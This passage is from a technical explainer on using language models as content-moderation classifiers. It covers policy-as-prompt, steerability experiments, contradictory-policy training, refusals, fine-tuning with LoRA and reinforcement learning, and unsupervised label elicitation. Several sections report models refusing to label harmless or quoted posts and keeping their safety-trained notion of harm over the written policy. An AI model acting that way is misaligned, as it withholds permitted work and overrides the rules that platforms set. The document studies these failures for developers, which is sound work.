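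If F1 improves but AUC does not, the definition has probably only changed how readily the model flags posts. The developer could get a similar result by moving the threshold on the old prompt.

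## What happens when the written policy conflicts with the model's safety training?

A model's labels should change when a developer changes a policy's rule, but not when the developer only rewords it. Suppose a forum for people recovering from drug addiction lets members describe the drugs they used to take, though many platforms would remove such posts. The forum can write this exception into its prompt. But the model's safety training may have taught it to associate drug use with harm, and it may still label these posts harmful despite the prompt.

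### Putting the rule in the prompt

Palla and colleagues at Spotify call this approach *policy-as-prompt*. When guidelines change, a classifier trained on annotators' labels still reflects the old ones, and relabelling the posts is often impractical. With policy-as-prompt, a developer can edit a sentence of the prompt without retraining the model.

Putting the policy in a prompt is convenient, but a misreading can do more damage. When annotators label thousands of posts, the other labels outweigh a few misreadings. In a prompt, the rule appears only once, and the model has to fill in whatever the text leaves out. It's also hard to check whether a model has interpreted a policy as its writers intended. Palla and colleagues note that developers often have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a comparison between the model's labels and people's.

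The gaps matter most where a rule departs from common practice. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health company that wants to allow general wellness advice but forbid diagnoses. A classifier that learned to treat all medical advice as risky might flag the wellness advice too.

### Do models follow the policy?

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tests 13 models on this question. Ten are general models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and three are specialist safety classifiers, including gpt-oss-safeguard.

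The researchers divide each judgement into two steps. The model first has to understand the content, which here means working out what kind of harm it mentions, if any, and how severe the mention is. It then has to apply the policy, which turns the kind and severity into a label. With x for the content and s for the policy:

label = g(h(x), s)

Here h is the understanding step and g is the applying step. Only g depends on the policy. A question about where to find help for an eating disorder is a mild mention of self-harm under any policy, but one policy may allow mild mentions and another may forbid them.

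The base policy covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. It generally allows neutral information about these topics and forbids content that promotes the harm, but it forbids anything about child sexual abuse. The researchers wrote two altered versions. One allows every mention of self-harm and forbids every mention of sex. The other forbids any mention of the five topics. Professional annotators had recorded the topic and severity of each request, so the researchers could work out the correct label under each policy without collecting new labels.

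They then measured steerability as the share of labels that change when policy s′ replaces policy s:

Steerability = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ | s′) ≠ f(xᵢ | s)]

The bracket equals 1 if the model f gives request xᵢ different labels under the two policies, and 0 otherwise. N is the number of requests.

The main dataset has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Under the base policy, removing the definition of "unsafe" from the prompt changed accuracy by about 0.02 or less, and if anything the models did slightly better without it. Under the altered policies, the models changed an average of 5% of their labels when they should have changed more than 15%. Their accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

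Even the 5% may overstate how well the models follow a new policy, because some of the changed labels may be wrong. Suppose a model labels 1,000 requests perfectly under the base policy, and a new policy changes the correct label for 150 of them. If the model changes 50 labels, all correctly, its accuracy under the new policy is 90%. If only 25 of the 50 changes are correct, its accuracy is 85%, the same as if it had ignored the new policy. The 5% may also include random changes, since the steerability formula does not subtract those that would occur on an identical rerun.

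When Weng and colleagues switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, far more verdicts changed, at least 32% for every judge. But their test concerned AI agents' actions, and models may have less settled ideas about those than about self-harm or sex. The switch may also have required many more verdicts to change.

The 13 models did use other information in the prompt. On 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised F1 by 0.06 on average, while an irrelevant explanation made little difference. This supports the division into two steps, since new facts can improve a model's understanding of a request, but a new rule has much less effect on the label.

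### Why the names of the labels matter

The researchers then removed the idea of safety from the task by asking the models to sort requests into categories 1 and 2, defined by the same boundaries that had separated "unsafe" from "safe". Under the altered policies, steerability more than doubled, though it still fell short of what the policies required.

If the models had misunderstood the requests or been unable to apply a rule with these exceptions, renaming the labels should not have helped. The new names changed only the link between the content and the word "unsafe". The researchers conclude that safety training gives models a *prior*, a learned expectation about which content is unsafe, and that the written policy often does not override it.

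An example with log-odds shows how this could work. The log-odds of a label are the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other label's, and independent evidence adds up on this scale. Suppose safety training gives neutral information about sex log-odds of 4 in favour of "safe", a probability of 98%. A policy that forbids all mentions of sex contributes −3, so the total is 1, or 73% safe, and the label doesn't change. If the labels are 1 and 2 instead, training contributes nothing, the total is −3, and the label that stands for "safe" has a probability of only 5%. With the original labels, a policy that agrees with the training and contributes +3 brings the total to 7, but the label would be "safe" even without the policy. This would explain why removing the base definition made so little difference.

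The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also rewrote the policy for the neutral version. The safety prompt defines low and high severity for each topic and leaves the model to convert severity into a label, whereas the neutral prompt states directly which content belongs in each category. The two prompts gave similar accuracy under the base policy, so the rewrite was not clearer in general, but it could still have made unusual rules easier to notice.

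The accuracy figures for the main dataset are also less clear-cut than the steerability result. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, as a percentage. The models judged either the requests alone or the requests with a chatbot's responses.

| Policy | Requests: safe/unsafe | Requests: 1/2 | With responses: safe/unsafe | With responses: 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
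| Base policy | 67.2 | 68.1 | 72.6 | 70.8 |
| Self-harm allowed, sex forbidden | 57.5 | 68.1 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Any mention forbidden | 54.1 | 55.9 | 68.4 | 49.4 |

Neutral names removed all of the loss in one case, made little difference in two, and reduced accuracy to the level of guessing in the fourth. On the study's two other datasets, they raised accuracy under altered policies by about 2 to 7 points in five of six comparisons. Neutral names are therefore worth trying, but a developer should check accuracy, not just count how many labels change.

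A control experiment tested whether models can apply a new definition of "unsafe" at all. Under an absurd policy, any mention of a ball sport was unsafe and everything else was safe. Most models scored above 95% on 240 texts about sports and other harmless subjects. A model that kept to the ordinary meaning of "unsafe" would have called every text safe and scored 58%. Llama Guard 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron safety guard did much worse than the others, perhaps because specialist safety training gave them stronger priors about what counts as unsafe.

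The researchers also paired the ball-sports policy with the 779 requests. None of the requests mentioned sport, so the correct label was always "safe", even for the harmful ones. Most models gave that label, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, mislabeled 15% to 45% of the requests.

This makes the prior seem less fixed. Most of the models could set aside their usual idea of harm when the policy was plainly about something else, but not when it looked like an ordinary safety policy with a few changes. A familiar-looking policy may lead the model to apply the usual boundary and overlook the exceptions. Developers might therefore put any departures from common practice first and give an example of each, though the study did not test this.

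Models also differ in steerability, or how well they adapt to an altered policy. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. Models that adapted well to one altered policy tended to adapt well to the other, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.65. Steerability had no reliable relationship with accuracy under the base policy, so a developer can't use an ordinary accuracy ranking to choose a steerable model.

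### Training on contradictory policies

If safety training makes a model attend too little to the policy, further training might make it attend more. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, propose *contradictory example training*, in which the same post appears with several policies and gets a different label under some of them. An invented set for the parcel company might look like this, with 1 for a violation:

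| Post | Strict: no insults or threats | Middle: no threats, however vague | Lenient: only threats that name a violent act |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your drivers are useless clowns." | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Lose my parcel once more and I'm coming down to the depot to sort you lot out." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "If he's late on Friday I'll break his arm." | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model that ignored the policy would have to give each post one fixed label and could get at most seven of the nine labels right, so a model that gets eight or nine right has to be using the policy.

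It might still get all nine right without reading the policies closely, by ranking the posts by severity and lowering its threshold whenever a policy sounds strict. CoPE's training data includes smaller policy variations that make this shortcut less useful. For each harm area, Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote a moderate policy and four versions that were stricter or more permissive. In some areas they then wrote three to five variants of each, for instance by changing a hate speech policy only to remove one protected group, which gave about 15 to 25 policies per area. To label posts correctly under these variants, a model has to notice which groups each policy covers.

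The method depends on clear policies. If a policy just bans offensive content about protected groups, a model can score well by relying on a general sense of what is offensive. To find unclear wording, the team had a language model rephrase each policy, then used a GPT-4-based tool to label posts under both versions. People reviewed only the posts that got different labels and revised the policy. The team repeated this process until the F1 score between the two sets of labels was above 0.9. The method is therefore unsuited to rules that careful readers would still interpret differently.

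Chakrabarti and colleagues used the data to train a LoRA adapter for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, so that the model answers with a single 1 or 0. They tested it on posts and policy variations held back from training. The table gives F1 as a percentage for five of the seven harm areas.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, own test set | 91 | 87 | 73 |
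| Hate speech, public ETHOS dataset | 84 | 84 | 74 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | 49 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 |

These are strong results for a model with 9 billion parameters. But Chakrabarti and Willner work at Zentropi, the company that makes and sells CoPE, and all but one of the tests in the table used the team's own data. On ETHOS, CoPE only tied with GPT-4o, and two guard models with fixed categories came close, at 82% and 83%. GPT-4o scored low on harassment because it flagged almost nothing, with 100% precision and 17% recall, so some of the gap may reflect its threshold for what counts as harassment. All the tests were in English.

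The results also don't isolate the effect of training on contradictory policies. To isolate it, the researchers would have to train the same Gemma model on the same posts with only one policy per harm area. The published scores combine strict and permissive policies, so they also don't show whether CoPE follows a policy that contradicts common norms as well as it follows a familiar one.

### Models that reason about the policy

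Another approach is to train a model to reason about the policy before it gives a label, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports multi-policy accuracy. The model receives several policies at once, and its answer counts as correct only if the labels are right under every one. A model that was right 90% of the time under each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right for only 59% of items. The gpt-oss-safeguard models scored higher on this measure than gpt-5-thinking and the original gpt-oss models. This result shows that they can apply several policies without confusing them, but not necessarily that they can follow a policy that conflicts with their safety training.

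Suleymanov and colleagues tested the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard on a rule well outside ordinary safety policy, Wikipedia's definition of vandalism. It labelled 90 of 100 edits correctly, compared with 86 for the gpt-oss model of the same size without the extra training. That difference is too small to establish that the extra training helped. The original model's high score fits the ball-sports result, since safety training probably has little effect on what a model classifies as vandalism on Wikipedia.

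Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, treated the policy as something that varies during training. Their data included 19 different lists of harm categories with 167 policies, among them rules from the human resources departments of technology companies and from schools and universities. The prompt for each training item contained a selection from the relevant list. The model first learned from 1,383 worked examples of reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

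R = R_format × (α₁ R_safety + α₂ R_category)

R_safety is 1 if the model correctly answers "safe" or "unsafe", and R_category is 1 if it names the right category. The weights α₁ and α₂ add up to 1. An answer in the wrong format gets no reward, and an overlong one gets half the reward. The category reward matters because a model can often guess that something is unsafe without reading the list, but it has to read the list to name the right category.

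The researchers tested the models on four datasets whose lists had not appeared in training. The table gives overall accuracy as a percentage.

| Model | Safe or unsafe | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 91.8 | 6.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 86.9 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with GSPR | 92.8 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3 8B before training | 92.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3 8B with GSPR | 93.1 | 79.9 |

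Llama Guard correctly judged whether content was safe or unsafe 92% of the time, but it almost never named the correct category because it could only answer with its own fixed categories. Safe-or-unsafe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model is using the policy it was given. The gains from GSPR were large for Qwen2.5 but small for Qwen3, which already did well from the prompt alone.

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 on the same data with a fixed set of policies in the prompt. Its category accuracy on new lists was 25%, and it rose to 74% when they used the varied prompts with the same rewards. Some of this rise may have come from the new prompt's instruction to name a category, but the result suggests that variety in training helps models use unfamiliar lists. As in OpenAI's test, though, the lists were new to the model but not designed to contradict what it had learned to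 treat as harmful.

### Refusals to label

Safety training can also stop a model from giving any label. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains how models come to refuse harmless text. A training request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains innocent phrases such as "Can you help me" and "create a video", and a model that learns to refuse the whole request may come to associate those phrases with refusal too. The paper covers requests for help, not classification, but a moderation prompt often quotes phrases that safety training targets, and the model may respond to the quoted post instead of labelling it.

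Refusals make results hard to compare. Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed to give a usable label for more than 10% of the items in SORRY-Bench because of content filtering, so *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* excludes it from that comparison. Dropping only the unlabelled items would have been misleading, since a model is likely to refuse the most harmful ones.

Suppose a test has 200 harmful posts, and a model refuses to label 60 of them and flags 126 of the other 140. Recall is 90% if the developer drops the refusals, 63% if they count as missed violations, and 93% if they count as flags. Counting refusals as flags can be misleading because models may refuse harmless posts that contain alarming words. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harm and refusal separately. A platform would do better to send refusals to a human reviewer and report how many there were.

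### Labels pulled towards neutral

A less visible problem arises if safety training makes a model choose the mildest available label. In *A bias towards neutrality?*, Rogers and Zhang (2025) compared how subject experts and GPT-3.5 labelled more than 14,000 posts about the Russia–Ukraine war from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, as pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. The experts labelled most of the posts pro-Russian, whereas GPT-3.5 labelled most of them neutral.

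Rogers and Zhang then gave the same task to early versions of four open models, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. An earlier study had ranked these by how often they refused to complete sentences that invited stereotypes, with Llama refusing most and Falcon least. All four models labelled most of the Weibo posts neutral, and ranking them by how often they did so gave the same order. If neutral labels and refusals were unrelated, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24.

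That is suggestive, but the differences in neutrality were small. Falcon often completed the offensive sentences, yet its labels were nearly as neutral as Llama's, so something other than safety training probably explains much of the effect. The prompt defined neutral posts as those that give factual updates without assigning blame. A post reporting that Hungary refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy mostly fits that definition, but the experts counted it as pro-Russian. In cases like this, the models may have followed the written rule while the experts used knowledge of Russian propaganda that the prompt did not contain. The prompt also asked for a summary of at most 20 words, which could have removed signs of the writer's attitude.

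The study's models are now several generations old, and detecting a stance on a war is different from detecting a content policy violation. The study still gives moderators a reason to check which label a model defaults to in uncertain cases. If that label is "neutral" or "safe", the model will miss veiled hostility.

### Suppressed or missing knowledge?

A model that refuses or gives a bland label may lack the relevant knowledge, or may have it but not express it. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these cases with survey questions about values. The study asked 26 models 864 questions and compared their answers with those of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa.

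For each refusal, they looked at the model's probabilities for the possible answers at the first token of its reply. They rescaled these to add up to one and took the average answer. The score for an answer ŷ, where y is the national average in the survey, was

1 − |ŷ − y| / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

On 29 sensitive questions about subjects such as gay rights and domestic violence, the hidden answers behind models' refusals scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers models gave freely. The gap is small, but if models refused because they knew less, we would expect the hidden answers to score lower. Zahraei and colleagues call this pattern an *alignment veto*.

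OLMo 3 32B's refusal rate on the sensitive questions rose from 9% after supervised fine-tuning to 36% after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Over the same period, the score for the answers it did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67. That score should have fallen if the training had erased the knowledge. The evidence is indirect, however, because the model was answering fewer questions by the end and may have stopped answering the ones it found hardest.

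The models failed in two ways, which call for different remedies. On 11 of the 29 questions, they often refused but were fairly accurate when they did answer. On nine others, mostly about gender equality, they answered readily but poorly. Asking how an average person from a country would respond, instead of asking the model directly, brought out some of the suppressed answers. Zahraei and colleagues expect the nine poorly answered questions to need new training data, because rewording can't supply an accurate view that the model never learned.

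Developers can run a similar check on harm labels. If a model refuses to label posts, a developer with access to its token probabilities can still compute P(1) / (P(1) + P(0)) for each one and see whether the score separates violations from harmless posts. A high AUC would suggest that the model can distinguish them even when it refuses to label them. However, Zahraei and colleagues tested only cultural questions, so it is unclear whether refusals to label harmful content follow the same pattern.

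### When the model's own idea of harm helps

The prior from safety training makes a model less likely to follow an unusual policy, but it also makes zero-shot classification work under an ordinary one. No policy can list every threat or slur, so a rule against threats is useful only if the model already recognises "sort you lot out" as a threat. Major AI companies also define harm in similar ways, and several worked together on a shared list of hazard categories, so a model's training often matches the policy a platform would write.

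Results on standard benchmarks support this. Suleymanov and colleagues compared many classifiers on eight safety datasets. Llama 3 70B, prompted to reason but given no explicit policy, averaged 86% accuracy. CourtGuard, their own system, has models argue over whether a text violates a written policy, and its best version reached 87%. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82%. With a simpler prompt, the same Llama model scored only 63%, so it had the knowledge but needed a suitable prompt to apply it.

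Some resistance to new policies may be desirable. A safety classifier that accepted any redefinition of harm would be easier to mislead with false information in its prompt. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that governments could use a classifier like theirs to suppress political speech, because it is designed to enforce whatever policy it is given. But a model that keeps applying the definition of harm it learned in training enforces its developer's values on every platform that uses it, including those with good reasons for different rules.

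A platform can measure how much this matters for its own policy:

1. Have people label a sample of posts under the policy.
2. Run the model without the policy, and set aside the posts on which it disagrees with the people.
3. Run the model with the policy, and count how many of those disagreements it corrects.
4. Check how many labels that were right without the policy are now wrong.

Suppose the recovery forum tests the model on 500 posts, and it matches the human labels on 460 without seeing the policy. With the policy, it corrects 10 of the other 40 and still gets the original 460 right. Overall accuracy is now 94%, even though the model has corrected only a quarter of the cases where the forum's rules differ from its own idea of harm. The forum can then repeat the test with neutral label names, or with a model trained on varied policies, to see whether that share rises.

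## How much does light fine-tuning add to a good prompt?

A developer who can't improve the prompt any further can still train the model on labelled posts. The recovery forum, for example, could label a few hundred posts about past drug use and fine-tune the model until it stopped flagging the ones the forum allows. This takes much more work than rewriting a sentence of the policy, so a fair test compares fine-tuning with the best prompt the forum could write. Many published studies compare it with a much weaker prompt.

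### Training on the label alone

The simplest method, *one-token training*, uses the same prompt as zero-shot classification:

1. Write the prompt for a labelled post, ending it where the answer should begin.
2. Add the human label as a single token, 1 or 0.
3. Run the model and read the probability it gives to that token.
4. Compute the loss, −ln P(label), and ignore the model's predictions for all the other tokens.
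5. Adjust the trainable weights slightly to reduce the loss, then move on to the next posts.

Step 4 matters because a policy may be a thousand tokens long. If every token counted toward the training loss, the model would mostly learn to predict the policy's text.

Suppose the label for the parcel customer's threat is 1. The bare question gave P(1) = 0.36 and P(0) = 0.54, so the loss is 1.02. If training only removed the 10% of probability on other words, P(1) would rise to 0.40 and the loss would fall to 0.92, but the model would be no better at recognising threats. To reduce the loss much further, training has to move probability from the answer 0 to the answer 1.

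LoRA limits which weights can change. In each layer, the model multiplies hidden states by large matrices of weights. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W, and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + (α / r) · BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns. The number r is the *rank*, and α is a constant that sets the size of the update. At rank 32, A and B each contain 131,072 numbers, so training changes 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% as many as the 16,777,216 in W. B usually starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until the first training step.

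The matrix A condenses the 4,096 numbers of a hidden state into 32, and the matrix B turns those 32 into a correction to the layer's output. If the hidden state already has a direction that separates threats from complaints, even a rank-1 update could detect it and use it to correct the output. But a small update doesn't prove that fine-tuning only drew out existing knowledge, because 262,144 numbers can also store a lot of new information.

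### Prompted and fine-tuned models on the same posts

In *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media*, Antypas, Sen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 6,000 tweets and tested them on 2,000 others. The tweets covered six categories: conflictual language, profanity, sexual content, drugs, self-harm and spam. They report that off-the-shelf models did 10% to 15% worse than fine-tuned ones. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage for deciding whether a tweet is sensitive and for naming its categories.

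| Model | Method | Sensitive or not | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (355 million parameters) | Fine-tuned | 82.4 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Zero-shot | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Few-shot | 74.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuned | 85.6 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4o | Zero-shot | 75.7 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | Few-shot | 83.3 | 67.9 |

On the first task, the gap of 10 points or more appears only with zero-shot prompts and weaker models. With a few labelled examples in its prompt, GPT-4o came within about 2 points of the best fine-tuned model on both tasks. Llama 3 8B gained almost nothing from examples, but fine-tuning added about 11 points on the first task and 17 on the second.

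The prompts were also weak because they named the categories but left out the annotators' definitions. The annotators' guidelines excluded tweets that merely talk about drugs, but the prompt covered any tweet about topics such as drugs or self-harm. A model that followed the prompt literally would flag a tweet about recovering from addiction, which would count as a mistake on the test. Such cases may be common, since "depression" and "mental" were among the words most typical of the harmless tweets. Adding a sentence to the prompt to clarify the definitions might have produced some of the gain from fine-tuning.

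The prompt also did not mention that a tweet counted as sensitive if one annotator said yes and the others were unsure. Llama's largest gain was for spam, where F1 rose from 21.6% to 61.2%, perhaps because it is hard to tell from the word "spam" alone which promotions count. Its smallest gain was for conflictual language, from 53.5% to 61.7%. Annotators had disagreed so much about hate speech that the researchers merged it with other attacks in this category.

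Nvidia's Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, compared Gemma 3 4B with a version they had fine-tuned using LoRA at rank 8. Their training data mixed human labels, public datasets and synthetic examples in 12 languages. These are the F1 scores for the harmful class on three text benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Requests: before | Requests: after | Responses: before | Responses: after |
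|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| WildGuard | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Fine-tuning added about 5 points for requests and 10 for responses. The model's list of harms comes from Aegis, so the gain on that benchmark may partly reflect shared conventions, but the gains on the other two benchmarks were similar. A 4-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning is only a moderate baseline. Singh and colleagues also trained the model to reason about custom policies when asked. Reasoning raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 on policies for a game but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 on policies for film.

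Other results look like large gains from fine-tuning but don't compare the tuned model with a prompted version of the same model. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) trained Microsoft's Phi-4 using LoRA at rank 16, with the frozen weights stored in 4 bits each. This kept memory use low, but the training data was large, at about 237,000 items from ten datasets. The resulting model, SafePhi, scored a macro-F1 of 0.89 on held-out items from those datasets, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation tool and 0.74 for Llama Guard. Phi-4 with a good prompt might have done better or worse than those two tools, so we can't tell from these scores how much the training added.

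Much of SafePhi's lead could come from recognising each item's source within the dataset. All 48,823 training items from a collection of Reddit comments labelled by emotion counted as safe, while 98% of those from a collection of slurs counted as unsafe. A classifier that identified only an item's source and applied that source's most common label would be right 82% of the time on the training mix, with a macro-F1 of about 0.81, higher than that of either moderation tool. On OLID, a set of tweets from outside the dataset, SafePhi's F1 was 0.52, compared with 0.73 for OpenAI's tool.

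Mon Gomis and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5 0.5B on at least 70,000 posts, balanced between hate and no hate. The fine-tuned model slightly outperformed two smaller encoders, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which read a whole text at once and do not generate any. Both encoders had F1 scores above 0.80 for each class after fine-tuning. The prompted baselines, Qwen without fine-tuning and a compressed version of Gemma 3 1B, were very weak. The students balanced the classes partly by oversampling the rarer one before they split the data, so the training set may have contained copies of some test posts.

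### Rewarding the right label

One-token training tells the model which label to give but not how to reach it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and receives a reward for the result. Liu and colleagues used a method called group relative policy optimisation, in which "policy" means the model's behaviour, not a content rule. For each post, the method has four steps:

1. Put the content policy and the post in the prompt, and sample several answers, each with reasoning and a label.
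2. Reward each answer, for instance with 1 if its label is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Subtract the group's average reward, μ, from each reward and divide by the standard deviation, σ.
4. Make answers with a positive result more probable and answers with a negative result less probable.

Step 3 gives each answer's *advantage*, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ. If six of eight answers are right, μ is 0.75 and σ is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, this reward does not favour any answer over another. The model can therefore learn only from posts that it labels correctly sometimes but not always, which makes the method closer to eliciting knowledge than to teaching it.

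On three of Meta's moderation tasks, Qwen2.5-VL 7B trained with reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples (200 for one task and 661 for another) often matched or beat the same model after supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands. When Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on thousands of labels, reinforcement learning usually added 5 to 15 points of recall at 90% precision, but the gain shrank as the supervised set grew into the tens of thousands.

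They then looked for the most useful training posts by sampling six answers to each from Qwen3 8B.

| Training posts | Number | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| All six answers right | 566 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Answers disagreed | 61 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The 61 posts on which the model gave conflicting answers were as useful as the full set. Liu and colleagues report a saving of up to 100 times over supervised fine-tuning. They chose these posts from a labeled set, but conflicting answers can be detected without labels, so a platform could look for such posts first and have its reviewers label only those.

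The comparison is less favourable to reinforcement learning than it sounds. The few hundred examples were high-quality and sampled in the same way as the company's expert test set, so if the larger supervised sets were noisier, better labels may explain some of the reduction in examples needed. Reinforcement learning also needs far more computation per label. On one task, the score rose from 0.17 with 8 sampled answers per post to 0.65 with 64. In another test, increasing the batch size from 128 to 2,048 raised recall at 90% precision from 0.18 to 0.85. A developer with good labels but a small computing budget could easily conclude that the method does not work.

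Rewarding only the label and the format also shortened the model's reasoning from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and the model tended to justify a label instead of working through the policy. Liu and colleagues added one reward for keeping to a target length and another, usually from a separate language model, for reasoning that applied the policy correctly. Together these raised Qwen3 8B's F1 on one task from 0.49 to 0.61, although the confidence intervals (0.41 to 0.58 and 0.51 to 0.71) overlap.

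Some of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from making the model more consistent. On one task, after supervised fine-tuning, a single answer was right 72% of the time and a majority vote over 32 answers was right 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a single answer to 82%, and voting then added only 1 point. Voting on the supervised model's answers gave half of that 10-point gain without further training.

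Liu and colleagues also measured how often at least one of several answers was right, as a rough upper limit on the accuracy possible with better selection among them. With only two labels, this measure is weak evidence of what the model knows, because random guessing would almost certainly be right at least once in 32 tries.

### Training without human labels

If a model already has a concept of harm, it may be able to supply its own training labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with a method called internal coherence maximization. It searches for a set of labels, D, with a high score:

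U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

The first term, *mutual predictability*, is high when the model can predict each label yᵢ for item xᵢ after seeing all the other labeled items in its prompt. I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The probabilities below are invented.

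| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label given the others | Sum of logs | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 |

Labelling every claim true is the most predictable pattern, but it contradicts itself. Of the three consistent patterns, the first best fits the model's concept of harmlessness. A human annotator's labels would normally show the model the right concept, but here the model recovers it itself, because labels that follow a familiar concept are easy to predict from one another.

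There are far too many possible labellings to test them all. The algorithm starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an item, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck after a poor start. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

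Their test closest to moderation used Alpaca, a dataset where the model must decide which of two responses to a request is more helpful and harmless. They trained the base model Llama 3 70B on 2,048 pairs, using LoRA at rank 16, and tested it on 933 others. It reached 68.0% accuracy when trained on its own labels, 65.5% with human labels and 65.2% with labels from GPT-4o. Each human training label came from one person, whereas the test labels were the majority view of four, so the model's own labels beat noisy human labels rather than ideal ones. The task also combines helpfulness with harmlessness, so the 2.5-point lead over human labels may have little to do with harm.

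A follow-up suggests that much of the gain on Alpaca came from showing the model what the task looked like. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, put a single example with a random label in the prompt. This raised accuracy well above zero-shot, to within 1 point of prompts with correctly labelled examples. A randomly labelled example shows the form of the question and answer without indicating what is harmful. They also found that the original prompts ended in a stray space, which made the base model likely to predict a number and may have weakened the baseline. When they ran the original algorithm on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

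Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, had more success with the same algorithm on moral judgements. Across four base models, its labels were at least 81% accurate on 2,024 everyday judgements from the Norm Bank collection, matching or exceeding the accuracy of fine-tuning on human labels. Results varied by type of judgement, with Llama 3.1 8B improving from 65% to 86% on common-sense morality but only from 52% to 60% on comparing how pleasant two outcomes were.

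Searching for coherent labels can recover only concepts that are already natural to the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains this in terms of description length. The most coherent labels are the ones that take the fewest bits to encode using the pretrained model's probabilities, and a rule that is very improbable under the model takes many bits. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this limit with a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun, on which their method did no better than guessing.

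Content policies contain many such rules. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to detect one of two kinds of incivility that varied across comments from a news site. Most methods detected toxicity, the more salient trait, even when the prompt asked for the other one. The written policy also struggled to override safety training, but here the model trains on its own misreading of the task, which could make the problem worse.

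Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets in which 99% or all of the examples were harmless, as they might be in an unfiltered sample of posts, and none of the methods worked reliably. Training without human labels is therefore most promising for broad, familiar harms, where a good prompt already works fairly well.

### What does the gain consist of?

A fine-tuned model may score higher because it ranks posts better, because its probabilities are better calibrated, because it answers in the right format, or because it has learned the annotators' habits. A developer can separate these with different measurements on the same test posts:

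| Possible gain | How to check |
|---|---|
| Ranking | Compare AUC, or recall at the same false-positive rate |
| Calibration | Adjust the prompted model's scores with two fitted numbers, then compare the losses |
| Answer format | Count unreadable answers and check how much probability the two labels receive together |
| Annotators' conventions | Ask the policy's authors to judge the posts on which the models disagree |

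The calibration check uses the logits of the two label tokens, z₁ and z₀. The developer fits a and b on a separate set of labelled posts:

log-odds of a violation = a(z₁ − z₀) + b

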